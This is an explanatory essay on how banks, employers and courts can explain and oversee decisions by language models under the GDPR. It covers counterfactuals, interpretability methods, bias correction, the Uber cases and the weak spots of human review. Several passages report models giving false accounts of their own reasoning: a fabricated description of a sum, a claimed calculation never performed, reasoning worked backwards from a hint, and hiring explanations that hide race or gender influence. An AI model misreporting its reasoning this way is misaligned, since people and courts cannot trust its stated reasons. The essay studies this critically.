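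Newer research tries to improve these explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the results of counterfactual tests to train models to report what influenced them. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures whether a suggested change alters the decision, how small the change is, and whether it involves the words that people marked as reasons. A bank should be wary of that last measure. If its model refused Ana because of her informal tone, an explanation that cites the reasons sensible people expect could score well and still be wrong.

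A bank can still use counterfactuals written by the model if it treats them as suggestions to test. If the model proposes 20 changes and the bank runs each 50 times, or 1,000 runs in total, it can discard the changes that don't alter the decision and report the smallest of the rest. The letter then depends on the test results, not on how well the model can predict its own decisions.

### Free text and linked facts

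Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell worked with columns of numbers, where one fact can be changed without changing the others. In Ana's file, the second late payment might appear in her payment record, in a reminder from the bank and in her own letter of apology. If the bank corrects only the record, the file will contradict itself, and the contradiction may affect the model's output. An employee or another model has to rewrite every passage that mentions the payment so that they all agree, without making the letter more polished.

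Text also has no obvious measure of distance. There is no standard way to compare a more formal letter with 300 euros of extra income, so the bank has to choose what counts as the "smallest" change. Image recognition models can give a different answer after changes that people barely notice, and a language model might likewise give Ana a different score because of a comma. That would be a mathematically valid counterfactual and a strong reason for Ana to contest the refusal, although it would not help her understand it.

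Facts about applicants are also often correlated. People with many years in the same job are usually older and often earn more. If the bank changes only Ana's time in the job, the model may be scoring a 24-year-old with fifteen years in the same job, and the result is little guide to how it treats real applicants. Calculating Shapley values requires many such combinations. The bank can avoid the worst ones by changing related facts together, but it then learns only their joint effect.

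The wording of the prompt matters most for people close to the threshold. In the experiment with 50 wordings, Llama's predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the point where they switched from one outcome to the other. The same applicant in that band might pass with one wording and fail with another. Someone who scored 59 therefore has a better case for calling the result arbitrary than someone who scored 30.

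### Choosing among true explanations

Several counterfactuals can be true at once. In the example with the four files, Ana would have averaged 66 without her late payments. With several years in her job, she would have averaged 60, which is just enough. The bank could tell her only about the job, and she would then not learn that her late payments lowered her average by more than twice as many points.

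A bank might do this to avoid an argument, or because the true list contains something embarrassing, such as her street name. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend offering several different counterfactuals, mainly because a single one might concern something the person can't change. That helps someone who wants to apply again, but the explanation the Court of Justice requires is mainly meant to help people contest the decision. Ana can't undo a late payment from last year, but she can dispute whether it was late. So the bank should start with the facts she could challenge, even if she can no longer change them.

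The best protection against selective explanations is to choose the tests in advance. The bank could test the same list of facts, including doubtful ones such as tone and address, for every rejected applicant and report each fact that makes a clear difference. It would need a strict standard for "clear", because if it tests 40 facts that have no influence and accepts results that chance would produce 5 percent of the time, it will find about two false influences per applicant.

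### Whether this satisfies the German court

SCHUFA's letters from 2023 rated each type of data on a scale from "++" to "–". According to Pfitzer, the Federal Court of Justice found this insufficient for an automated decision. SCHUFA had to explain the weighting, the criteria behind the ratings, and obvious puzzles such as widely differing scores, but it did not have to show that its method was scientifically sound.

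A single tested counterfactual probably falls short of this. Ana learns from it that one fewer late payment would usually have been enough, but not how much her payment record mattered compared with her job or her letters. The SCHUFA letters covered every type of data and were still rejected. The bank could reply that the German court was applying the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, which accepts counterfactuals. But that judgment does not allow a bank to leave out relevant information, as it would by mentioning only the job when it knows the late payments mattered most.

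Shapley values come closer, because −11 and −5 do compare the two facts. The bank could also calculate them for whole types of data. With three types (the application form, the payment record and the correspondence), it needs only eight versions of the file, or 400 runs at 50 each. To show how the model rates a payment record, it could add the average scores for zero, one, two and three late payments. Its letter might then read:

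> Our software gave you a score of 54, and we require 60. We tested how your details affected this score. Compared with someone who has no late payments and has spent several years in the same job, you lost about 11 points for your two late payments and about 5 for having been in your job only eight months. With one late payment instead of two, you would have passed in 41 of 50 tests. An extra 200 euros of income a month made no clear difference.

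If the tests also showed that a more formal letter would have raised her score, the bank would have to add that.

This letter should satisfy the demand for weighting if courts accept weights measured in tests. They have good reason to, because the purpose is to let Ana understand and contest the result, and the bank has no other weights from a language model that she could use. The argument against accepting them is that SCHUFA was asked for the rules it had applied, whereas the bank can only report how its model behaved in tests. A court that insists on the actual rules would reject this letter and probably any other explanation of a language model's score.

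Widely differing scores would be more awkward to explain. SCHUFA could attribute them to its use of different methods for different industries. But if Ana's file scored 54 on Monday and 61 on Tuesday, the bank would have to write that the difference was due to chance. That would be true, but Ana could use it to argue that the refusal was arbitrary. The bank can reduce the problem by averaging many runs before it decides, but it must then explain the average.

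Such a letter can also cover only the factors the bank tested. Arcuschin and colleagues had a second model propose influences that people might overlook, and a bank could do the same. But if the order of the documents in Ana's file lowered her score and nobody thought to try a different order, the bank would not discover the effect however many times it ran the model.

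## Reading the computation inside the model

Interpretability researchers examine the calculation itself to find influences that nobody thought to test. They record the numbers inside a model while it processes a text and work out what those numbers represent. If this worked completely, a bank could describe the procedure it "actually applied" without inferring it from outside the model. So far, researchers have traced parts of short calculations, and in one case they found that a model had described its own method wrongly. They have also corrected most of the race and gender bias in some models' hiring decisions, although this did not explain any single decision.

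### From activations to features

As a language model processes Ana's file, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations depend on the file, while the weights are the same for every applicant, so whatever the model has inferred about Ana must be somewhere in the activations.

The simplest way to search a model's activations for information is with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the activations alone. Researchers might label 1,000 letters as formal or informal, record the activations for each letter, and train the probe to predict the label. If it predicts well on new letters, the activations contain information about tone, but this does not show that the model uses that information.

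A probe also finds only what its makers look for. Examining neurons one by one does not help much, because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on the activations, tries to undo this. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

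x ≈ x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m

Each d_j is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and z_j is the strength of that feature in this text. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ_j |z_j|

The first part penalises an inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and label the feature. In Ana's file, a feature labelled "missed payment" might be active while almost all the others are zero.

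### From features to an answer

An attribution graph shows how features lead to one particular output token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for most of the original's neurons. The graph connects the features that are active for a given prompt, and the strength of each connection is

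influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The researchers then remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the answer changed to Sacramento.

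Another example was closer to deciding a case from a file. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check. The model answered "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, although the prompt had not mentioned that condition. In the graph, the pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. Ana would benefit from a similar account of which facts mattered, how much, and what the model inferred from them. But this was a textbook case, and the researchers warn against relying on such tools in place of medical experts.

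### A wrong explanation of a correct sum

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When asked how it got there, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to compute only the last digit, 5. Together they produced 95.

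According to the researchers, the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but it developed its way of adding during training without examples of that method to copy.

If this were a credit score, the explanation would fail the *Dun & Bradstreet* test. It gives the right inputs and result, but not the procedure the model applied. With a sum, this hardly matters, because anyone can check that 95 is correct. But Ana can't work out the correct credit score herself, so a false account of the method could lead her to contest a step that never took place.

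This was one sum in one small model, and the explanation came after the answer. Steps that a model writes before its answer can reflect calculations it actually performs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the expected intermediate step appeared in its features. Claude also claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. Someone who read only the text could easily have believed either account. When Claude was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

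### Bias in hiring and how to correct it

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen candidates whose files differed only in signs of race or gender. The prompts included an instruction not to discriminate. With these simple prompts, interview rates differed by less than 2 percentage points in the four open models. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Across all settings, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

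The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. An employer who tests a prompt and later changes one sentence of it can't assume the result still holds.

The stated reasons revealed none of this. The researchers examined 63 résumés where changing the candidate's apparent race or gender had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender.

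The researchers then corrected the open models from inside. They averaged the activations for texts about each group and used the difference between the averages to find a direction in the activations that tracks race, and another that tracks gender. While a model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups:

v' = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 1 and 3, a candidate at 2.8 moves to 2, and everything unrelated to the direction stays the same.

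This reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in every case. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Instructions alone are less reliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models still favoured women in a Japanese setting when the prompt told them to ignore names and gender.

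The bias does not always favour the same group. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models favoured non-white candidates when job adverts used inclusive language and disadvantaged them when adverts mentioned cultural fit. Karvonen and Marks had removed the diversity phrases from Meta's text, but the bias remained, so the wording can't be the only cause. Their correction should work whichever group the bias favours, but it covers only two groups for race and two for gender. An employer worried about age or disability would have to find and test the directions for those traits separately. A rejected candidate also can't learn from the correction what did count against her.

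### Information a model holds but does not use

A model can encode race without race affecting its decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27 percent of applicants with typically white names and 27.13 percent of those with typically Black names. Inside the model, however, the difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer until the last one, where it almost disappeared.

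When the researchers amplified this difference and added it to the middle layers, the model refused nearly all the applicants with white names whom it had approved. Pushing in the opposite direction had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, approvals of applicants with Black names were the easiest to reverse.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditors should test a model's internals as well as its decisions. This is sensible advice for a supervisor, because the hidden difference might affect decisions under a different prompt. But the researchers multiplied the difference by up to 40, so the experiment shows what the model could do when the difference is amplified, not what it did to the original applicants. If race had no effect on an applicant's result, it was not part of the procedure actually applied to her.

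The two researchers also searched four layers with sparse autoencoders and found no feature for race. The information may have been spread across many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small. Either way, an auditor who relied on a list of features would have missed the information.

### Doubts about features, and the state of the art

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Yet all four reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of their variation.

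The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models, but restricted parts of the autoencoders to random or nearly random values. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well people or software could interpret their features, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and did equally well in a test of targeted editing. A feature with a convincing label may therefore not be a unit the model uses. If a court's expert found a feature in Ana's case and labelled it "unreliable payer", the bank would have good reason to ask how the same test performs with random features.

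Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described sparse autoencoders as valuable in June and reported work on a new variant. A newer approach divides up the model's weights instead of its activations. But according to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), the resulting graphs show only how strongly the parts influence one another, and nobody can calculate the output from them without the original model.

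Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), that a partial analysis can create false confidence if the harmful behaviour lies in a part nobody examined. They also report that corrections that add a fixed direction to the activations often weaken on new kinds of input. Karvonen and Marks's correction held up across several settings, but an employer would still have to test it on its own files. The survey also discusses AI agents that investigate other models, for which internal tools have not yet shown a clear advantage over changing the inputs and observing the results.

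### How much the methods explain and what they cost

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. There is no single figure for the share of a computation that the methods explain, but Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give several partial measures in *Circuit Tracing*. In a small test model, their best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of cases. In one example graph, they could trace 61 percent of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features. The rest passed through "error nodes", which represent what the replacement model failed to reproduce.

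These figures also leave out how the model selects which earlier words to use, because the method takes the model's attention as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the correct year from a multiple-choice list, the graph showed that it had picked option B but not how it had identified B as correct. A graph of a model choosing between "approve" and "refuse" could have the same gap.

Each graph explains only one token. If a model returns Ana's score as a single token, one graph might cover that step. But if it first writes a chain of thought of 2,000 tokens, each of those would need its own graph. According to Anthropic, it took a person a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, and Ana's file could contain thousands. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling of features, which should save some of this time.

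Someone also has to train the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip, for a model with 2 billion weights, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. At an assumed 3 dollars an hour, the larger job would cost about 11,500 dollars, which a bank could easily afford. But the bank would need a new replacement model for each new version of its language model, and the leading language models are probably much larger than these two.

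A bank that uses its model only through an online interface can't use any of these methods, because it receives the output but not the activations. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in the commercial models but correct it only in the open ones. The bank would have to switch to a model it can run itself or have the developer do the analysis.

### Ana, a court's expert and the supervisory authority

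A raw attribution graph would be useless to Ana. Even after researchers remove the weak connections, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so sending it to her would be like sending her the formula. Someone would have to explain it in plain words. The addition case shows that this can take just two sentences, but whoever writes them decides what to leave out.

An expert who examines the model in confidence for a court could do more, especially with a specific question to test. Suppose Ana suspects that the model lowered her score because her letter mentioned an illness. The expert could suppress the features related to illness and rerun her file. If her average score rose from 54 to 61, that would be strong evidence that the illness had counted against her. If it stayed the same, the expert might have missed some of the relevant features. Lindsey and colleagues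 make a similar point about safety audits, where finding no problem is only weak evidence that none exists.

In this example, the expert could more easily delete the sentence about the illness and compare the scores. Looking inside the model is more useful when the expert can't cleanly remove the information, for instance because the model could infer someone's ethnicity from her school, address and phrasing together.

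A supervisory authority can already benefit most from these methods, because it looks for patterns across many people and does not have to explain each decision. It could measure discrimination with pairs of files, apply a correction like Karvonen and Marks's, and measure again. They found the directions with invented texts, so an authority would not need to collect real applicants' ethnicity. But it could not certify that a model is free of discrimination. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), the related problem of proving that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms is largely unsolved, even when the weights are public.

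### The case for models that need no such analysis

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with models that people can understand from the start, rather than use opaque models and then try to explain them. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, expresses doubt that a black box is ever necessary for such decisions and advises developers to aim for an interpretable model that is just as accurate.

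The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment supports this argument legally, because a bank that scores applicants with a short table of points can meet the judgment's requirements without features, replacement models or access to any model's weights.

Interpretable models can still be too complex for the people they affect. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, points out that laypeople may need a separate explanation even when a model is interpretable. A bank can check such an explanation against the real calculation. Rudin's approach makes a model's rules visible, but it does not guarantee that they are fair. Amsterdam's Smart Check was interpretable and used only fifteen inputs, and it still discriminated.

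Accuracy is a stronger objection if the language model finds something useful that a table of points would miss. That seems unlikely for credit data in columns. Tripathy and Buckmann cite several studies in which language models generally predicted less well than established models. Some established models are also hard to interpret, so these results do not prove that a simple scorecard would do as well. But they do give a bank with only income, debts and payment records little reason to choose a language model.

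Unlike a scorecard, a language model can read free text. But even if a bank uses the model only to extract facts for a scorecard, Tripathy and Buckmann warn that bias could enter through those facts. If the model recorded one applicant's illness as a "temporary difficulty" and another's as "unstable income", the scorecard would add up the wrong points, even though every step of the addition was visible. Ana could still see the entry "unstable income" and dispute it, which she can't do with an activation.

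Rudin's case is therefore strong for ordinary loans, where most of the relevant facts fit in a table. It is weaker for an employer choosing among 300 people with very different careers, because reducing their applications to fifteen fields could discard much of what makes someone suitable. The employer should still have to show that the language model chooses better candidates than a simpler method, because the model's rejections will be much harder to explain.

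## Human review in court and in experiments

A bank that cannot explain its language model may prefer to have an employee check every refusal. This can take the refusals outside Article 22 GDPR, but only if the employee has a real influence on the decision. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court found that the staff who checked the results of Uber's fraud software had no such influence. Experiments also give reason to doubt that reviewers will have it, since people who were free to reject biased recommendations often followed them, although reviewers with their own information did better.

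### Before the decision or on request

Ana's bank could have a loan officer examine her file before it decides. If the examination is genuine, the bank's decision falls outside Article 22, although a vendor's score can still be an automated decision if the officer draws strongly on it. Alternatively, software could refuse the loan and an officer could look at the file only if Ana objects. Article 22(3) guarantees this human intervention, but the original refusal is still automated, so the bank needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) and must give Ana an explanation.

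Review on request also misses most errors if few people ask for it. If a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 5 percent of them object, and the reviewer corrects half of those cases, only 25 people get their loan. Many people may not know they can object. In a survey the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

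A review on request has the advantage that Ana can tell the reviewer a bank error caused one of her late payments. An officer who reads only the file would not know this. A careful bank would therefore ask her about doubtful facts before it decides.

### What counts as meaningful

The EU's data protection authorities addressed sham reviews in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) explains that, under these guidelines, Article 22 still applies if the reviewer simply approves whatever the software returns. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a summary of the 2017 draft, says that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected adds.

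In March 2025 the Dutch authority went further in its own draft. It argued that reviewers must have the authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it, PPC Land reports. Authority on paper can have little effect. If a loan officer can confirm a refusal with one click but needs a manager's signature to reverse it, agreeing with the model is much easier than disagreeing.

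Italian judges had set a stricter limit for public bodies in 2019, after the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools and sent thousands of them to the wrong posts. An administrative court in Lazio held that software may only assist in such procedures and can never replace an official's judgement, however precise it becomes (Biber 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). Under this approach, a welfare office could not justify replacing officials with a language model by showing that the model is accurate.

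### Four Uber drivers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software looked for suspicious patterns, such as many cancelled rides in a short time, and passed its findings to a risk team in Kraków.

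According to the law firm De Clercq's summary of the first judgment in the case, Uber said that its employees investigated the facts using internal protocols and their own experience, and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found the human intervention meaningful.

The Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, two of the reasons were that Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions and that nothing showed anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The messages to the drivers also named no specific conduct. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in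 which the team had talked to a driver after a first warning before deciding whether to deactivate the account.

The fourth driver had a personal interview before Uber deactivated his account. The court found that the interview made it plausible enough that a person had really intervened.

The two courts assessed the same procedure and differed mainly in what they accepted as proof. Uber's procedure had written protocols and required two employees to agree, but this did not satisfy the Court of Appeal without evidence of what the employees had actually done. Uber could have strengthened its case with fairly simple records, such as how many of the software's fraud signals the team rejected and why. A bank whose loan officers check a language model's refusals should expect to be asked for the same kind of evidence.

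However, the interview is weaker evidence than the court's conclusion suggests. It shows that someone at Uber talked to the driver, but not that anything he said could have changed the result. If Ana's loan officer calls her, listens for ten minutes and then signs the refusal the model proposed, the call may have had no effect on the decision.

### What a genuine review costs the person

The fourth driver also lost his claim for information about the software. The court read Article 15(1)(h) GDPR as covering only decisions that fall under Article 22, so once a person had genuinely intervened, Uber did not have to explain its logic to him. The other drivers won on this point. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), an annotation of the three judgments, reports that the companies had to tell them which factors had counted and how much weight each had at an aggregated level. Uber and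 Ola objected that fraudsters could use such information, but the court considered it disproportionate to withhold everything.

In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to carry out the judgment, according to the EU agency Eurofound, and the penalties came to 584,000 euros.

Metikoš criticises the narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. His point is even stronger for language models, since a loan officer who reads a model's half-page summary may review it carefully and still depend on what it contains. Under the narrow reading, Ana would then have a real human decision but no right under the GDPR to learn how the summary was produced. The AI Act's right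 to an explanation closes part of this gap because it applies even if a person decides.

In the linked judgments, the court went beyond deactivation and, according to Biber, also treated ride assignment, price calculation, driver ratings and fraud probability scores as automated decisions. A foundation has since brought a class action against Uber over how it sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. According to the claims on the Dutch judiciary's website, Rechtspraak, the foundation argues, among other things, that the system decides without any human intervention which rides and income drivers get.

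### The fine of 825 million euros

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over other deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a French human rights organisation passed to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority found that the decisions violated Article 22 and that Uber had told drivers too little about them.

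Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could challenge them. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many people were affected overall. The fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a legal maximum of 4 percent.

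Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has made a final decision yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* of October 2026. If Uber shows on appeal that employees took part in the permanent deactivations, the judges will have to examine what those employees did, as the Amsterdam court did in 2023.

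The temporary suspensions matter more to banks and public bodies. Organisations often let software act first and have a person review the case later, because they regard the first step as provisional. In the authority's view, suspending a driver who cannot earn money until that review is already a decision. If a welfare office's language model suspends Ana's payments on suspicion of fraud and an official examines the file two weeks later, the suspension is probably an automated decision, even if the official's review is excellent. The office could avoid this by continuing the payments until the official has decided.

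Employers will face closer attention, because the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities work together, has chosen automated recruitment for its 2027 enforcement action.

### Reviewers who follow biased advice

The Amsterdam court looked for evidence that reviewers had taken part, and did not have to ask whether reviewers who take part catch errors. The main reason to doubt that they do is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when they have reason not to. Biber cites two explanations from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc: people regard automated systems as inherently superior, and they avoid demanding mental work.

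In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with the help of an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the first system's discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices.

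In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. This suggests one reason why formal authority had so little effect here. A loan officer may be allowed to reject the model's score but not know whether the bank wants her to.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from simulated language models that favoured particular racial groups to different degrees. Without recommendations or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of all groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. Some did so even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

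The participants in this experiment were not professional recruiters and had no real vacancies to fill, so the 90 percent should not be read as an estimate for a personnel department. But the experiment isolates the effect of the advice well, because similar people, given comparable résumés, chose fairly until the recommendations changed.

Part of the problem is that a reviewer usually sees one file at a time. If a model approves 50 percent of the applicants in one group and 44 percent of equally good applicants in another, each refusal can still look reasonable, because many applicants in both groups are borderline. The bias is visible only in the totals, so an officer will not find it by examining a single file, however carefully.

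A language model adds another difficulty, since it can give persuasive reasons for its recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's answers to questions about texts, whether or not the answers were correct. Those explanations came from simpler systems than today's language models, whose stated reasons read better and often leave out what changed the answer. An officer who reads that Ana's "monthly budget is already tight" may stop looking for anything else.

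### Reviewers who caught errors

Results from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are more encouraging. Staff there decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a risk score that software calculates from public records. For a time, a fault made the software show wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

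The staff did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had information that the score did not reflect, above all what the caller had told them. They also used the score in their daily work and had previously decided such cases without it.

The participants in the Washington experiment had only the résumés and the recommendation. If two candidates are about equally qualified, nothing in their résumés shows that the recommendation is wrong. But a caller's description of a well-fed, cheerful child can contradict a high risk score. A review of Ana's refusal is therefore more likely to help if the officer reads her original documents or talks to her, instead of reading only what the model wrote about those documents.

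Automation bias is not universal. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) report three experiments in the Netherlands that compared how far people followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. They found that participants did not defer more to the algorithm. In one experiment, participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern. It took place shortly after the scandal over the Dutch tax administration's wrongful fraud accusations against parents who received childcare benefit, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

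This does not contradict the Washington results, because a model's advice can influence people strongly without influencing them more than a colleague's would. It makes no difference to Ana whether the officer trusts the model because it is a machine or would have trusted any recommendation on the screen.

When reviewers see the system's advice also matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before relying on a system's advice, for example by having them decide on their own first. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. A bank that chooses a review screen by asking its loan officers which they prefer may therefore get one that leads them to accept more wrong suggestions.

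### Does required review make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. He finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. The policies are written as if they could, so an agency may introduce a flawed algorithm and cite an official's supervision as a safeguard. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

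Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

Staff in Allegheny did catch errors, which counts against the first part of his argument in its most general form. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) offer a more constructive answer by naming conditions under which oversight can work: the overseer must be able to influence the outcome, have access to the relevant facts, be in control of her own actions and intend to do the job properly. A tired officer with a quota does not meet the third condition, control of her own actions, even if the bank has given her every formal power.

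Green's second point still holds despite these replies. In the passenger data ruling, for example, the Court of Justice accepted a system whose hits were mostly wrong, partly because it assumed that officers would correct them. Nobody had to show how many wrong hits the officers missed. But abolishing the review would not help the passengers whom officers did clear. It would be better to require anyone who relies on human review to test it, as Green concludes for public agencies, and this applies equally to a bank.

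### A test for the bank

No court has yet prescribed such a test, but the guidelines, the Uber judgment and the experiments together suggest what it should contain.

The bank should first check that its officers can reverse the model's result as easily as they can confirm it. It can count the clicks and signatures each requires, and look at what happens to officers who often reverse results. If their bonus depends on the number of files they close, reversals cost them money.

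The officer also needs enough time to read each file. An officer who handles 120 refusals in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If Ana's application and letters come to 3,000 words, reading them once at 240 words a minute takes twelve and a half minutes. The officer therefore cannot have assessed all the relevant data, even if the bank's protocol requires it. The bank can measure the time spent on each refusal from its own logs.

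The officer should also read the file and record her own decision before the software shows her the model's verdict, including the score, the summary and the reasons. If her decision differs from the model's, she writes down which one she follows and why. This takes longer than checking the model's results, and a bank that bought the model to save reading time will not like it. The bank could limit the procedure to proposed refusals, which are the decisions people are most likely to contest.

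A measured override rate is necessary but not enough. Suppose the model refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and two officers each review all the refusals:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals reversed | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 10 | 70 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 90 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 180 | 60 |

Both have an override rate of 10 percent. Officer A reverses refusals at random and leaves more wrong decisions than the model did alone. In general, if e is the share of the model's refusals that are wrong, c the share of wrong refusals that the officer corrects and w the share of correct refusals that she reverses, then

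share of wrong decisions after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

and the review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w. The more accurate the model, the harder this becomes, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct results to spoil.

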